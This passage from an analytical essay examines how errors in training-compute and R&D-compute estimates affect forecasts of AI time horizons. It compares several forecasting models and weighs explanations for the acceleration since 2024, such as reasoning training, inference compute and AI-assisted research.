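The rate of algorithmic progress, g_A, is the growth in effective compute needed to produce the observed growth in the time horizon, minus the growth in training compute. The calculation combines METR's data with Epoch AI's compute estimates for all the non-Chinese models that had them. It gives a g_A of 1.265 (95% interval 0.667 to 3.614), or about 3.5-fold a year.

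Overestimating training-compute growth lowers this remainder by the same amount. If the estimate of g_C is 0.3 too high, roughly the difference between 4.5-fold and 3.3-fold growth, the true g_A is 1.565, which means algorithms improved 4.8-fold a year. If the estimate is 0.3 too low, the true g_A is 0.965, or 2.6-fold a year.

The published interval doesn't fully account for errors in the compute estimates. Whitfill and colleagues calculated it by drawing random samples from METR's data and varying γ, so it reflects uncertainty about the horizons and the elasticity. If the compute estimates for recent models were all too high, the whole interval would shift.

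Even so, γ is the larger source of uncertainty. If the true γ were 10% lower than the estimate, g_A would also be about 0.3 higher. If γ were estimated from a graph with Likely-grade errors, it would be 27% too low, and the remainder would imply that algorithms improved more than 9-fold a year.

None of this changes the main forecast, which doesn't use g_A, but it matters to a forecaster who expects compute and algorithms to grow separately. Suppose training-compute growth slows to 2-fold a year while algorithms keep improving at the estimated rate. With a g_A of 1.265, the horizon doubles every 9.4 months. With a g_A of 1.565 it doubles every 8.1 months, and with 0.965 it doubles every 11.0 months. Over ten doublings, the gap between the fastest and slowest of these rates adds up to more than two years.

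Errors in training compute estimates directly affect the forecast dates because the equation contains g_C, the growth rate of training compute. Replacing g_C with the growth rate of total R&D compute would avoid these errors, but any difference between the two growth rates would then be counted as part of algorithmic progress.

### Forecasts that depend on levels

A constant-factor error in compute estimates doesn't cancel when a forecast compares compute with a fixed number of FLOP, so it moves the forecast date. Epoch AI, for example, expects tens to hundreds of models to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. If every training estimate were three times too high, and compute grew 4.2-fold a year, the number of models above that threshold would reach any given count about nine months later than forecast. This error matters more for training estimates than for R&D totals because such thresholds apply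 to individual models, and a company's R&D total doesn't show how many of its models exceed one.

The forum post on compute and task length also depends on absolute levels of compute. It extends its fitted line to about 10³⁵ FLOP for a task that takes a person 100 years. It estimates that a year of training on 500,000 "units" of Nvidia's GB300 would provide at most about 10³¹ FLOP, which would correspond to tasks that take a person around 2.5 months.

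The upper limit seems to count each unit as a rack of 72 chips. Half a million single chips of that generation, each performing about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, would perform only about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year at the post's 90% utilisation. That is roughly 140 times less than the upper limit, and on the same line the corresponding task length falls from 2.5 months to two or three days. The mistake would not have affected a forecast that compared only growth rates, as long as it applied to every year.

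Whitfill and colleagues' concave version, which allows for the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen results, uses a level too. In it, γ falls as training compute rises:

γ = b × C^ρ

Here b is a constant and ρ (rho) is negative. The curve fits slightly better than a straight line, with an R² of 0.972 instead of 0.949. It also delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two, because each doubling of the horizon needs more compute than the last, so slower compute growth adds more delay at every step. Whitfill and colleagues therefore regard their main result as a lower bound on the delay if returns are diminishing.

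To calculate γ from OpenAI's R&D total, they set C at one-tenth of the total. This assumption doesn't cause the longer delay, because they then choose r so that the predicted horizons match the observed ones. Suppose ρ is −0.1 and C is really 20% of the total. Doubling C lowers γ by 7% in every year, and the fit compensates by raising 1 + r by 7%. An r of 0.95 would become 1.09, and the dates would stay the same.

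No single value of r can compensate for a change in training's share of R&D compute, because the resulting error varies from year to year. If the share fell from 45% in 2018 to 10% in 2025, then with ρ at −0.1 the assumed γ would be 16% too high in 2018 and correct in 2025. The R&D total is more vulnerable to this error because it contains no information about the share. Estimates of OpenAI's training compute would supply C directly, although the estimate for GPT-4 is Speculative.

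## What do other forecasting models take as input?

Most other forecasts of AI progress also start from compute, but forecasters disagree about what makes algorithms improve. Whitfill and colleagues use experimental compute alone. Others use researchers' labour, a mixture of labour and experiments, or research spending in dollars, and some extend the past rate of progress. Forecasters also divide a company's compute in different ways, often with little evidence.

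### Forecasts before 2025

Early forecasters compared computers with the human brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that Hans Moravec used the number of operations a brain performs each second to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything, would arrive. In 1988 he expected AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. His method needed only the speed of computers, not training compute or R&D compute.

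Ajeya Cotra switched to training compute in 2020. She estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, converted expected algorithmic progress into extra training compute, and got a median date of 2050. An interactive model from Epoch AI similarly combined investment in training, the cost of compute and algorithmic progress.

These forecasts needed no data on experiments because they projected algorithmic progress separately. The drawback is that slower compute growth doesn't slow their projected algorithmic progress. If r were 0.95 and algorithms kept improving at their old rate, halving compute growth would reduce the time horizon's growth by about 26%, compared with 50% in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

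Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model added experimental compute and AI labour as inputs. It originally predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and with newer data the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s, roughly a decade earlier.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

AI 2027 is an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), its supplement on computing power, starts with the world's supply of AI chips, then estimates how much of it the leading company uses and how that company divides its compute. In the forecast, the supply grows 2.25-fold a year and the company's share grows 1.5-fold, so the company's compute grows about 3.4-fold a year.

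Dean considers his estimates of supply uncertain but informed, and calls the division within the company "a best guess not an informed forecast".

| Use of the leading company's compute | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| AI research assistants | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
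| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| *Training as a share of R&D compute* | *62%* | *57%* | *24%* |

The first six rows cover all of the company's compute. The last row excludes compute for customers and monitoring, to allow comparison with other estimates of the training share. Dean's 62% for 2024 is close to the 60% of R&D compute spending that OpenAI's investor documents listed as training, but about six times the share that Epoch AI traced to the final runs of released models.

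Dean's own examples also suggest that 40% of all compute is too high. He has OpenAI using 100,000 H100s for four months of pre-training and another two and a half months of reinforcement learning. That is only 22% of the year's compute, given his average of 250,000 H100s. Other training runs might account for the rest, but he doesn't describe any.

An error in this share directly changes the size of the predicted training runs, because Dean calculates them from the company's total. He also assigns the whole training share to one model at a time. His forecast was much better for the company than for its models:

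- For 2025, he expected the leading company to use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI used about 900,000.
- He expected a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to finish in February 2026. The largest known run in July 2026, Grok 4, was only about an eighth as large.

Unless a company has kept a much larger run secret, Dean's main mistake was in how much compute he assigned to each final run.

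The proportionality assumption also fails in his forecast because the compute shares change. Between 2024 and late 2027, training compute grows 30-fold, while all other R&D compute grows about 150-fold. If r is 0.95, a forecaster who used only training compute would underestimate the combined effect of training and experiments by 19%, while one who used total R&D compute would overestimate it by 4%. The second error is smaller because the training share falls from 62% to 24%, passing through 51%, the share at which the errors from using the total cancel.

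Starting from a lower share would remove most of that advantage. If training took 10% of R&D compute in 2024 and the rest of Dean's forecast were right, training compute would grow about 185-fold and its share would rise instead of falling. Using training compute would then overestimate the combined effect by 11%, and using total R&D compute would underestimate it by 8%.

### Experiments and labour together

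The model behind AI 2027's dates used only labour to predict algorithmic progress. Its successor, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, also uses experimental compute. It still multiplies training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute, just as Whitfill and colleagues' model multiplies C by A.

A reader who discussed the model with two of its developers summarised the equations. The central one gives X, the rate at which a company can carry out experiments:

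X = [α(E^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

E is experimental compute, L is coding labour adjusted for diminishing returns, and α is here the weight of compute. The exponent 0.65 means that doubling experimental compute increases useful input by only 57%. With ρ at about −0.155, labour and compute are slightly harder to substitute for each other than in the Cobb–Douglas form, so experiments become the bottleneck if AI systems write code almost for free. The model multiplies X by research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) and uses the result in the same kind of equation for algorithmic progress that Whitfill and colleagues use.

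With median parameters, and after a small correction in January 2026, the new model predicts a "superhuman coder" in December 2031, about five years later than a comparable version of the old one. The developers attribute roughly one year of the difference to experimental compute, one to slower projected growth in compute and staff, two to research automation having less effect before that point, and one to updated parameters.

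The model has separate inputs for training and experiments, but according to the reader's summary, it allocates a fixed percentage of compute to each, which is equivalent to the proportionality assumption. A wrong percentage may not matter much, because the model also takes the growth of software efficiency in 2024 as an input, which would compensate for some of the error. A change in the percentages would matter more. If companies shifted compute towards experiments, as Dean expected, the model would overestimate the growth of training compute and underestimate the growth of experiment compute.

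Another reader asked why the developers hadn't assumed that companies divide their compute optimally between experiments and training. One developer replied that he had considered this but was unsure what "optimal" should mean. For example, a company that wanted the best model at the end of the year would use all its compute for experiments until a certain date and then all of it for training.

Whitfill and colleagues argue that total compute may be enough if companies divide it well. Their argument requires the best split between training and experiments to stay steady, but that split can depend on when a company wants its next model. A year's total averages over these shifts, though it can still be misleading if a release falls just after the year ends.

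### Spending as the input to research

*GATE*, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, measures the input to algorithmic progress in dollars:

growth rate of software efficiency = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

S is software efficiency, I is spending on software research, and θ (theta) sets how productive that spending is. If φ (phi) is positive, improvements become harder to find as software gets better. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes GATE as using experimental compute, but GATE's equation contains only total spending. GATE's developers chose total spending to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately.

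Measuring research input in dollars avoids having to decide whether research depends more on chips or people. But the same budget can buy different amounts of compute from one year to the next. After GPU-hour prices rose 30% in early 2026, a fixed budget bought 23% fewer chip-hours for experiments, but GATE's measure of research input would have stayed the same.

The model divides compute between only two uses, training and inference. It sets the split by optimisation instead of taking it from company data. An imaginary planner chooses the split that gives people the most valuable consumption over time. All training compute adds to a single largest run.

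The model has no separate category for experiments, so users have to be careful about what they count as training compute. If someone used a company's total R&D compute when only a tenth of it went to final runs, the largest run would look ten times too big. If compute grew 4.2-fold a year and algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow about 15-fold a year, so the model would predict any given capability about ten months too early.

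In GATE, a model that uses more inference compute on a task can also sometimes match a model trained with more compute. In GATE's example, 100 times as much inference compute has the same effect as ten times as much training compute, up to a limit. Even exact training compute figures would therefore be an incomplete measure of capability, since two users can get different results from the same model by using different amounts of inference compute.

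### Counting models above a threshold

Some forecasters predict how many models will exceed a regulatory compute threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP will rise from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030. Its inputs include investment and the distribution of compute.

A forecaster who starts from total compute has to assume what share goes to training. Public estimates for 2024 range from about 40% to 90%. If a forecaster used 90% when the true share was 40%, every predicted training run would be 2.25 times its actual size. With training compute growing 4.2-fold a year, models would cross a given compute threshold about seven months later than forecast.

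But these percentages may not be shares of the same total. Dean's 40% is a share of all compute, including customers' use. The 90% can't be a share of all OpenAI's compute in 2024, because about a quarter of its compute spending went to serving customers. It could be a share of R&D compute, in which case the comparable figure from Dean is 62%. The difference between 62% and 90% would move the threshold date by only about three months.

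Neither figure is close to the roughly 10% of R&D spending that went to OpenAI's final runs. Using 62% when the true share was 10% would overestimate the size of the runs about sixfold and make the forecast about 15 months too early. A forecaster could catch an error that large by checking whether the method gives the right number of models for past years.

### Forecasts from dates, scores and revenue

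The simplest way to predict a benchmark score is to plot past scores against release dates and extend the line. METR did this with time horizons. Such a forecast can't be affected by errors in compute estimates, but it also can't account for a slowdown in compute growth.

Training compute shows a slowdown, but it can be a poor predictor when developers change their methods. A curve based on compute alone would probably have predicted that GPT-5 would be weaker than GPT-4.5, while a trend based on release dates would have predicted an improvement.

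*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* combines the two approaches. It uses a model of past inputs to convert METR's trend over time into a trend over effective compute, then extends that trend to estimate how much effective compute an AI would need to automate coding. The result stays close to a forecast based on dates alone as long as inputs keep growing at their past rates, but if compute growth slows, the predicted horizon also grows more slowly. Overestimating compute by the same factor every year should have little effect, because the same error appears in both the required and the projected compute.

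One developer says the model doesn't have to use the time horizon for this step, and he would like to interpret effective compute as general capability, something like Epoch AI's capabilities index. Such a score can help predict results on a benchmark on which few models have been tested. It needs no compute data, but the forecaster still has to project the score from either dates or compute.

The developers also give some weight to revenue. Leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031. Companies report revenue more often than compute, but nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to AGI.

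### Data on models and data on companies

Comparing models requires a training compute estimate for each one. The test on Llama and Qwen could not have used R&D totals, because Meta's total doesn't show how much more compute went into the 405-billion-parameter model than the 8-billion-parameter one. Fitting a curve of benchmark scores against compute, or counting models above a compute threshold, also requires figures for individual models.

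Projecting algorithmic progress requires company-level data. Experiments that improve a model may take place long before its final training run, and researchers can use what they learn in several later models. Adding up training compute for released models leaves out the compute used for these experiments.

A capability forecast usually needs both training compute estimates and total R&D compute. If only a company's total is available, the forecaster has to estimate the share used for training, and should compare the resulting training run sizes with those of known models.

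## Which measure fits the progress since 2024?

Neither measure of compute has grown fast enough to explain AI progress since 2024. Time horizons have been doubling about every four months, compared with seven months over the longer record. The growth in OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025 would imply a doubling time of 8 to 11 months, and the growth in the best models' training compute would imply two years or more. R&D compute fits the progress better, but most of the acceleration must have come from something else.

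### How much progress sped up

The clearest sign of faster progress comes from Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of tasks that METR (2026) released in January. METR expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
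| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

At 89 days per doubling, the horizon grows about 17-fold a year. But that figure is based on few models, and METR gives no confidence interval for it, though it gives one of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* puts the doubling time since 2024 at four months, or 8-fold growth a year. Epoch AI found a smaller change. In its analysis, the horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. Four months is a reasonable middle value.

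METR's time horizons are of little use for measuring progress after spring 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Globaia gives the highest horizon as roughly 17 hours, which is above that limit.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, so it doesn't depend on METR's tasks alone. According to Epoch AI, the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A later Epoch AI analysis found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

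### What each measure predicts

Whitfill and colleagues' forecasting rule can be tested on the recent past by replacing future compute growth with recent growth. The table starts from the old doubling time of seven months and also shows how fast each kind of compute would have had to grow to produce a four-month doubling time.

| Input | Earlier growth per year | Recent growth per year | Predicted doubling time | Growth needed for four months |
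|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, ten largest models | 4.2-fold | No clear increase | 7 months | 12-fold |
| Training compute, best-performing models | About 5-fold | Less than 1.6-fold | 24 months or more | 17-fold |
| OpenAI's R&D compute | 3.3-fold | 2.1- to 2.9-fold | 8 to 11 months | 8-fold |

Among the inputs that match the progress being measured, R&D compute has the smaller error. The largest models give the prediction closest to four months, but they don't suit this test because METR's trend follows the models with the longest horizons, which weren't always the largest.

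GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released just over five months earlier, yet Epoch AI scores GPT-5 at 150.0 and GPT-4.5 at 137.6. A forecast based on training compute would have predicted a decline, whereas OpenAI's R&D spending was at least rising that year.

Using both kinds of compute doesn't solve the problem. Suppose training compute grew 1.6-fold a year and experimental compute 3-fold. With a horizon elasticity of 0.454 and an r of 0.95, the horizon would grow only about 2-fold a year.

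Growth in Anthropic's compute spending fits the progress since 2024 better. By Tom's Hardware's estimate, Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use grew about 5-fold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. If horizons grew as fast as that spending, they would double about every five months. But this is growth in dollars over a single year, and without a comparable earlier series we can't tell whether it accelerated.

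### Reasoning training

Developers began training models to reason at length at about the time progress sped up. DeepSeek's models give an unusually clear example of what this training does. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model to reason, so the two models share the same pre-training, and it released them less than four weeks apart. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7. At 14 points a year, that difference equals nearly six months of progress.

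Training compute includes reasoning training, but it counts every operation equally. If an operation spent on reinforcement learning improves a model much more than one spent on pre-training, developers can speed up progress by shifting compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, without changing the total.

Some of this gain may be temporary. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that progress will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. Developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning quickly at first because they started from so little. In a forum comment, Popst makes a similar argument about methods that are expensive to scale but started from very low levels.

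The evidence so far only partly supports this view. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several trends by how well they predicted later results. On three of four measures of capability, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump, as expected under the temporary explanation, but afterwards they also improved two to three times as fast as other models.

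That faster growth had not faded by mid-2026. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose at about 15 points a year. But developers may still have been expanding reinforcement learning during that time, and outsiders don't know how much further they could expand it.

Reasoning training may also have changed the horizon elasticity, which Whitfill and colleagues estimated from Llama and Qwen models that had not received it. If the elasticity is still 0.454 and training compute grew 1.6-fold a year, algorithms would have had to improve about 60-fold a year to produce 8-fold growth in the horizon. If reasoning training doubled the elasticity, the required improvement would be only about 6-fold a year. Their rule assumes a constant elasticity, so after such a change it would give the wrong forecast with either compute measure.

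### Compute spent while answering

Reasoning models can also use far more compute on each task by writing out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A model's measured horizon can therefore rise because someone uses more compute to run it. Training compute leaves out this extra compute because it is used after the model is trained. R&D compute includes it when the developer's own staff use the model, but not when customers do.

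Such gains are less useful than gains from training, because users pay for them again on every task. They may also run out when the extra compute costs more than the work is worth.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that unsustainable growth in inference compute was probably not the main cause. A comment on it suggests checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the length of task they can complete (their time horizon). Suppose the horizon doubles every four months and the cost of a task at that horizon doubles every three. After a year, the model can complete tasks 8 times as long, but each costs 16 times as much, so the cost per hour of human work has doubled. If cost doubles more slowly than the horizon, the model gets cheaper relative to human workers, and the progress is easier to sustain.

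Earlier estimates also suggest that inference compute would have had to rise enormously to explain the whole acceleration. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every four months doubles about 2.6 more times than one that doubles every seven months, which makes it about 6 times longer. At an elasticity of 0.454, that is equivalent to about 50 times more training compute. In GATE, a 100-fold increase in inference compute is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. If that ratio held for larger increases, matching the 50-fold increase would take about 2,500 times as much inference compute per task.

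This calculation is rough, because neither estimate comes from METR's tasks, and reasoning training may have made the exchange rate more favourable. Still, it suggests that longer answers alone are unlikely to explain the progress. Longer answers and reasoning training together are a much more plausible explanation, since the training teaches a model to use the extra compute.

### AI systems doing research

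AI systems that help with research could speed up algorithmic progress without a matching increase in compute. The best evidence is METR's investigation of Anthropic, which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR's main public evidence was Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Scores on that index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

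Epoch AI's scores for Anthropic's released models show a similar acceleration. They rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast, from Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5. This comparison uses only three models, whose scores each have an error of a few points, but it doesn't rely on internal data.

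METR's finding cannot explain the acceleration of 2024, because almost all of its comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, comes after Epoch AI's index sped up. Popst argues that the index sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools were much help to researchers. If so, AI research assistance can explain only a second, later acceleration. That acceleration may also be smaller than it looks, since METR warns, according to Infobae, that the earlier growth may have been unusually slow.

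The Indian Express reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, but experimental compute could still have played a role. METR roughly estimates that AI use caused 80% of the speed-up. That leaves only a fifth for all other causes, but the chips that run AI research assistants are also part of R&D compute. A forecaster would therefore see some of this change in total R&D compute but none in training compute.

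Other explanations fit the length of the speed-up less well. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted.

Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

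METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) bases a separate estimate on Anthropic's report that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

Even if Kwa is right, doubling the output per researcher less than doubles progress. If labour has a weight of 0.33 in research and compute has the remaining 0.67, it raises the total research effort by only about 26%. Either METR's estimate of AI's contribution is too high, or research depends more on labour than that weight implies.

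### Changes in the tests

Some of the measured acceleration comes from METR's new tasks. On the old tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, so the horizon doubled every 188 days on average between their releases. On the new tasks, the same two models have horizons of 3.5 and 214 minutes, a doubling every 148 days.

METR considers the new suite an improvement, partly because it has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. But METR measured how long people take for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. If the estimates are too long, the newest models' horizons will be too long as well, because the longest tasks affect those models most.

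Developers could also have trained their models on similar tasks. Most of the tasks that take between a minute and several hours come from a collection called HCAST. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, which have probably ended up in training data. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, notes that the task descriptions are public too. Many of the tasks that take 1.5 to 3.5 hours involve cybersecurity or machine learning, so a developer could buy or generate training examples that resemble them.

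These problems can't fully explain the acceleration, because it also appears on Epoch AI's index and on a set of mathematics benchmarks. But the acceleration may be narrower than it looks, since Epoch AI found none on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers have probably trained their models less for such conditions. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

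### Why the causes are hard to separate

Developers introduced reasoning training, expanded reinforcement learning and began using more compute to generate answers within a few months of each other. Epoch AI notes that these changes overlap, so its comparison of reasoning models with other models measures their combined effect. Developers began using AI to assist with research later, while they were still changing their training methods.

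The data also cover few models. Only 11 in METR's new suite set a record when they came out, and several curves fit Epoch AI's data almost equally well. A forecaster could fit these results by attributing most of the progress to reasoning training or by attributing more of it to the compute used to answer questions, and the data give little basis for choosing between them.

Each cause implies a different forecast. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will reach one working year, or 2,000 hours, in about September 2028. If reasoning training gave only a temporary boost and the doubling time returns to seven months at the start of 2027, it will reach one working year in about January 2030. If AI research assistance continues to speed up progress, the date could be earlier than 2028. These dates don't account for a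 slowdown in compute growth.

### Slower compute after faster progress

The predicted effect of a compute slowdown depends heavily on which period a forecaster uses to calculate the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. If compute growth fell to 2-fold a year, the horizon would double every 12 months based on the longer record, but every four to six months based only on recent growth, with horizons growing 8-fold a year and R&D compute 2.1- to 2.9-fold.

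The second forecast credits compute with gains that probably had other causes, and the problem is worse with training compute. If the best models' training compute grew 1.6-fold a year while horizons grew 8-fold, the same rule would predict a doubling time of less than three months, which is even faster than today's pace. That prediction would follow from an increase in training-compute growth that is small compared with the recent change in horizons.

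OpenAI has also raised its spending plans since the September 2025 projection that Whitfill and colleagues used, and by July 2026 they had reached $856 billion. If the extra money buys more R&D compute, the projected slowdown becomes smaller or later, and the forecast dates move earlier. Some of the money may instead pay for higher chip prices or for serving more customers.

The timing of the extra spending matters too. Suppose a slowdown halves compute growth, so that the horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. If higher spending postpones the slowdown by a year, the horizon doubles 1.7 times that year instead of 0.86 times. Making up the difference at the slower rate would take 12 months, so each year of postponement brings every later milestone forward by a year. Extra spending that came only in 2030 would do much less for milestones that AI might reach before then.
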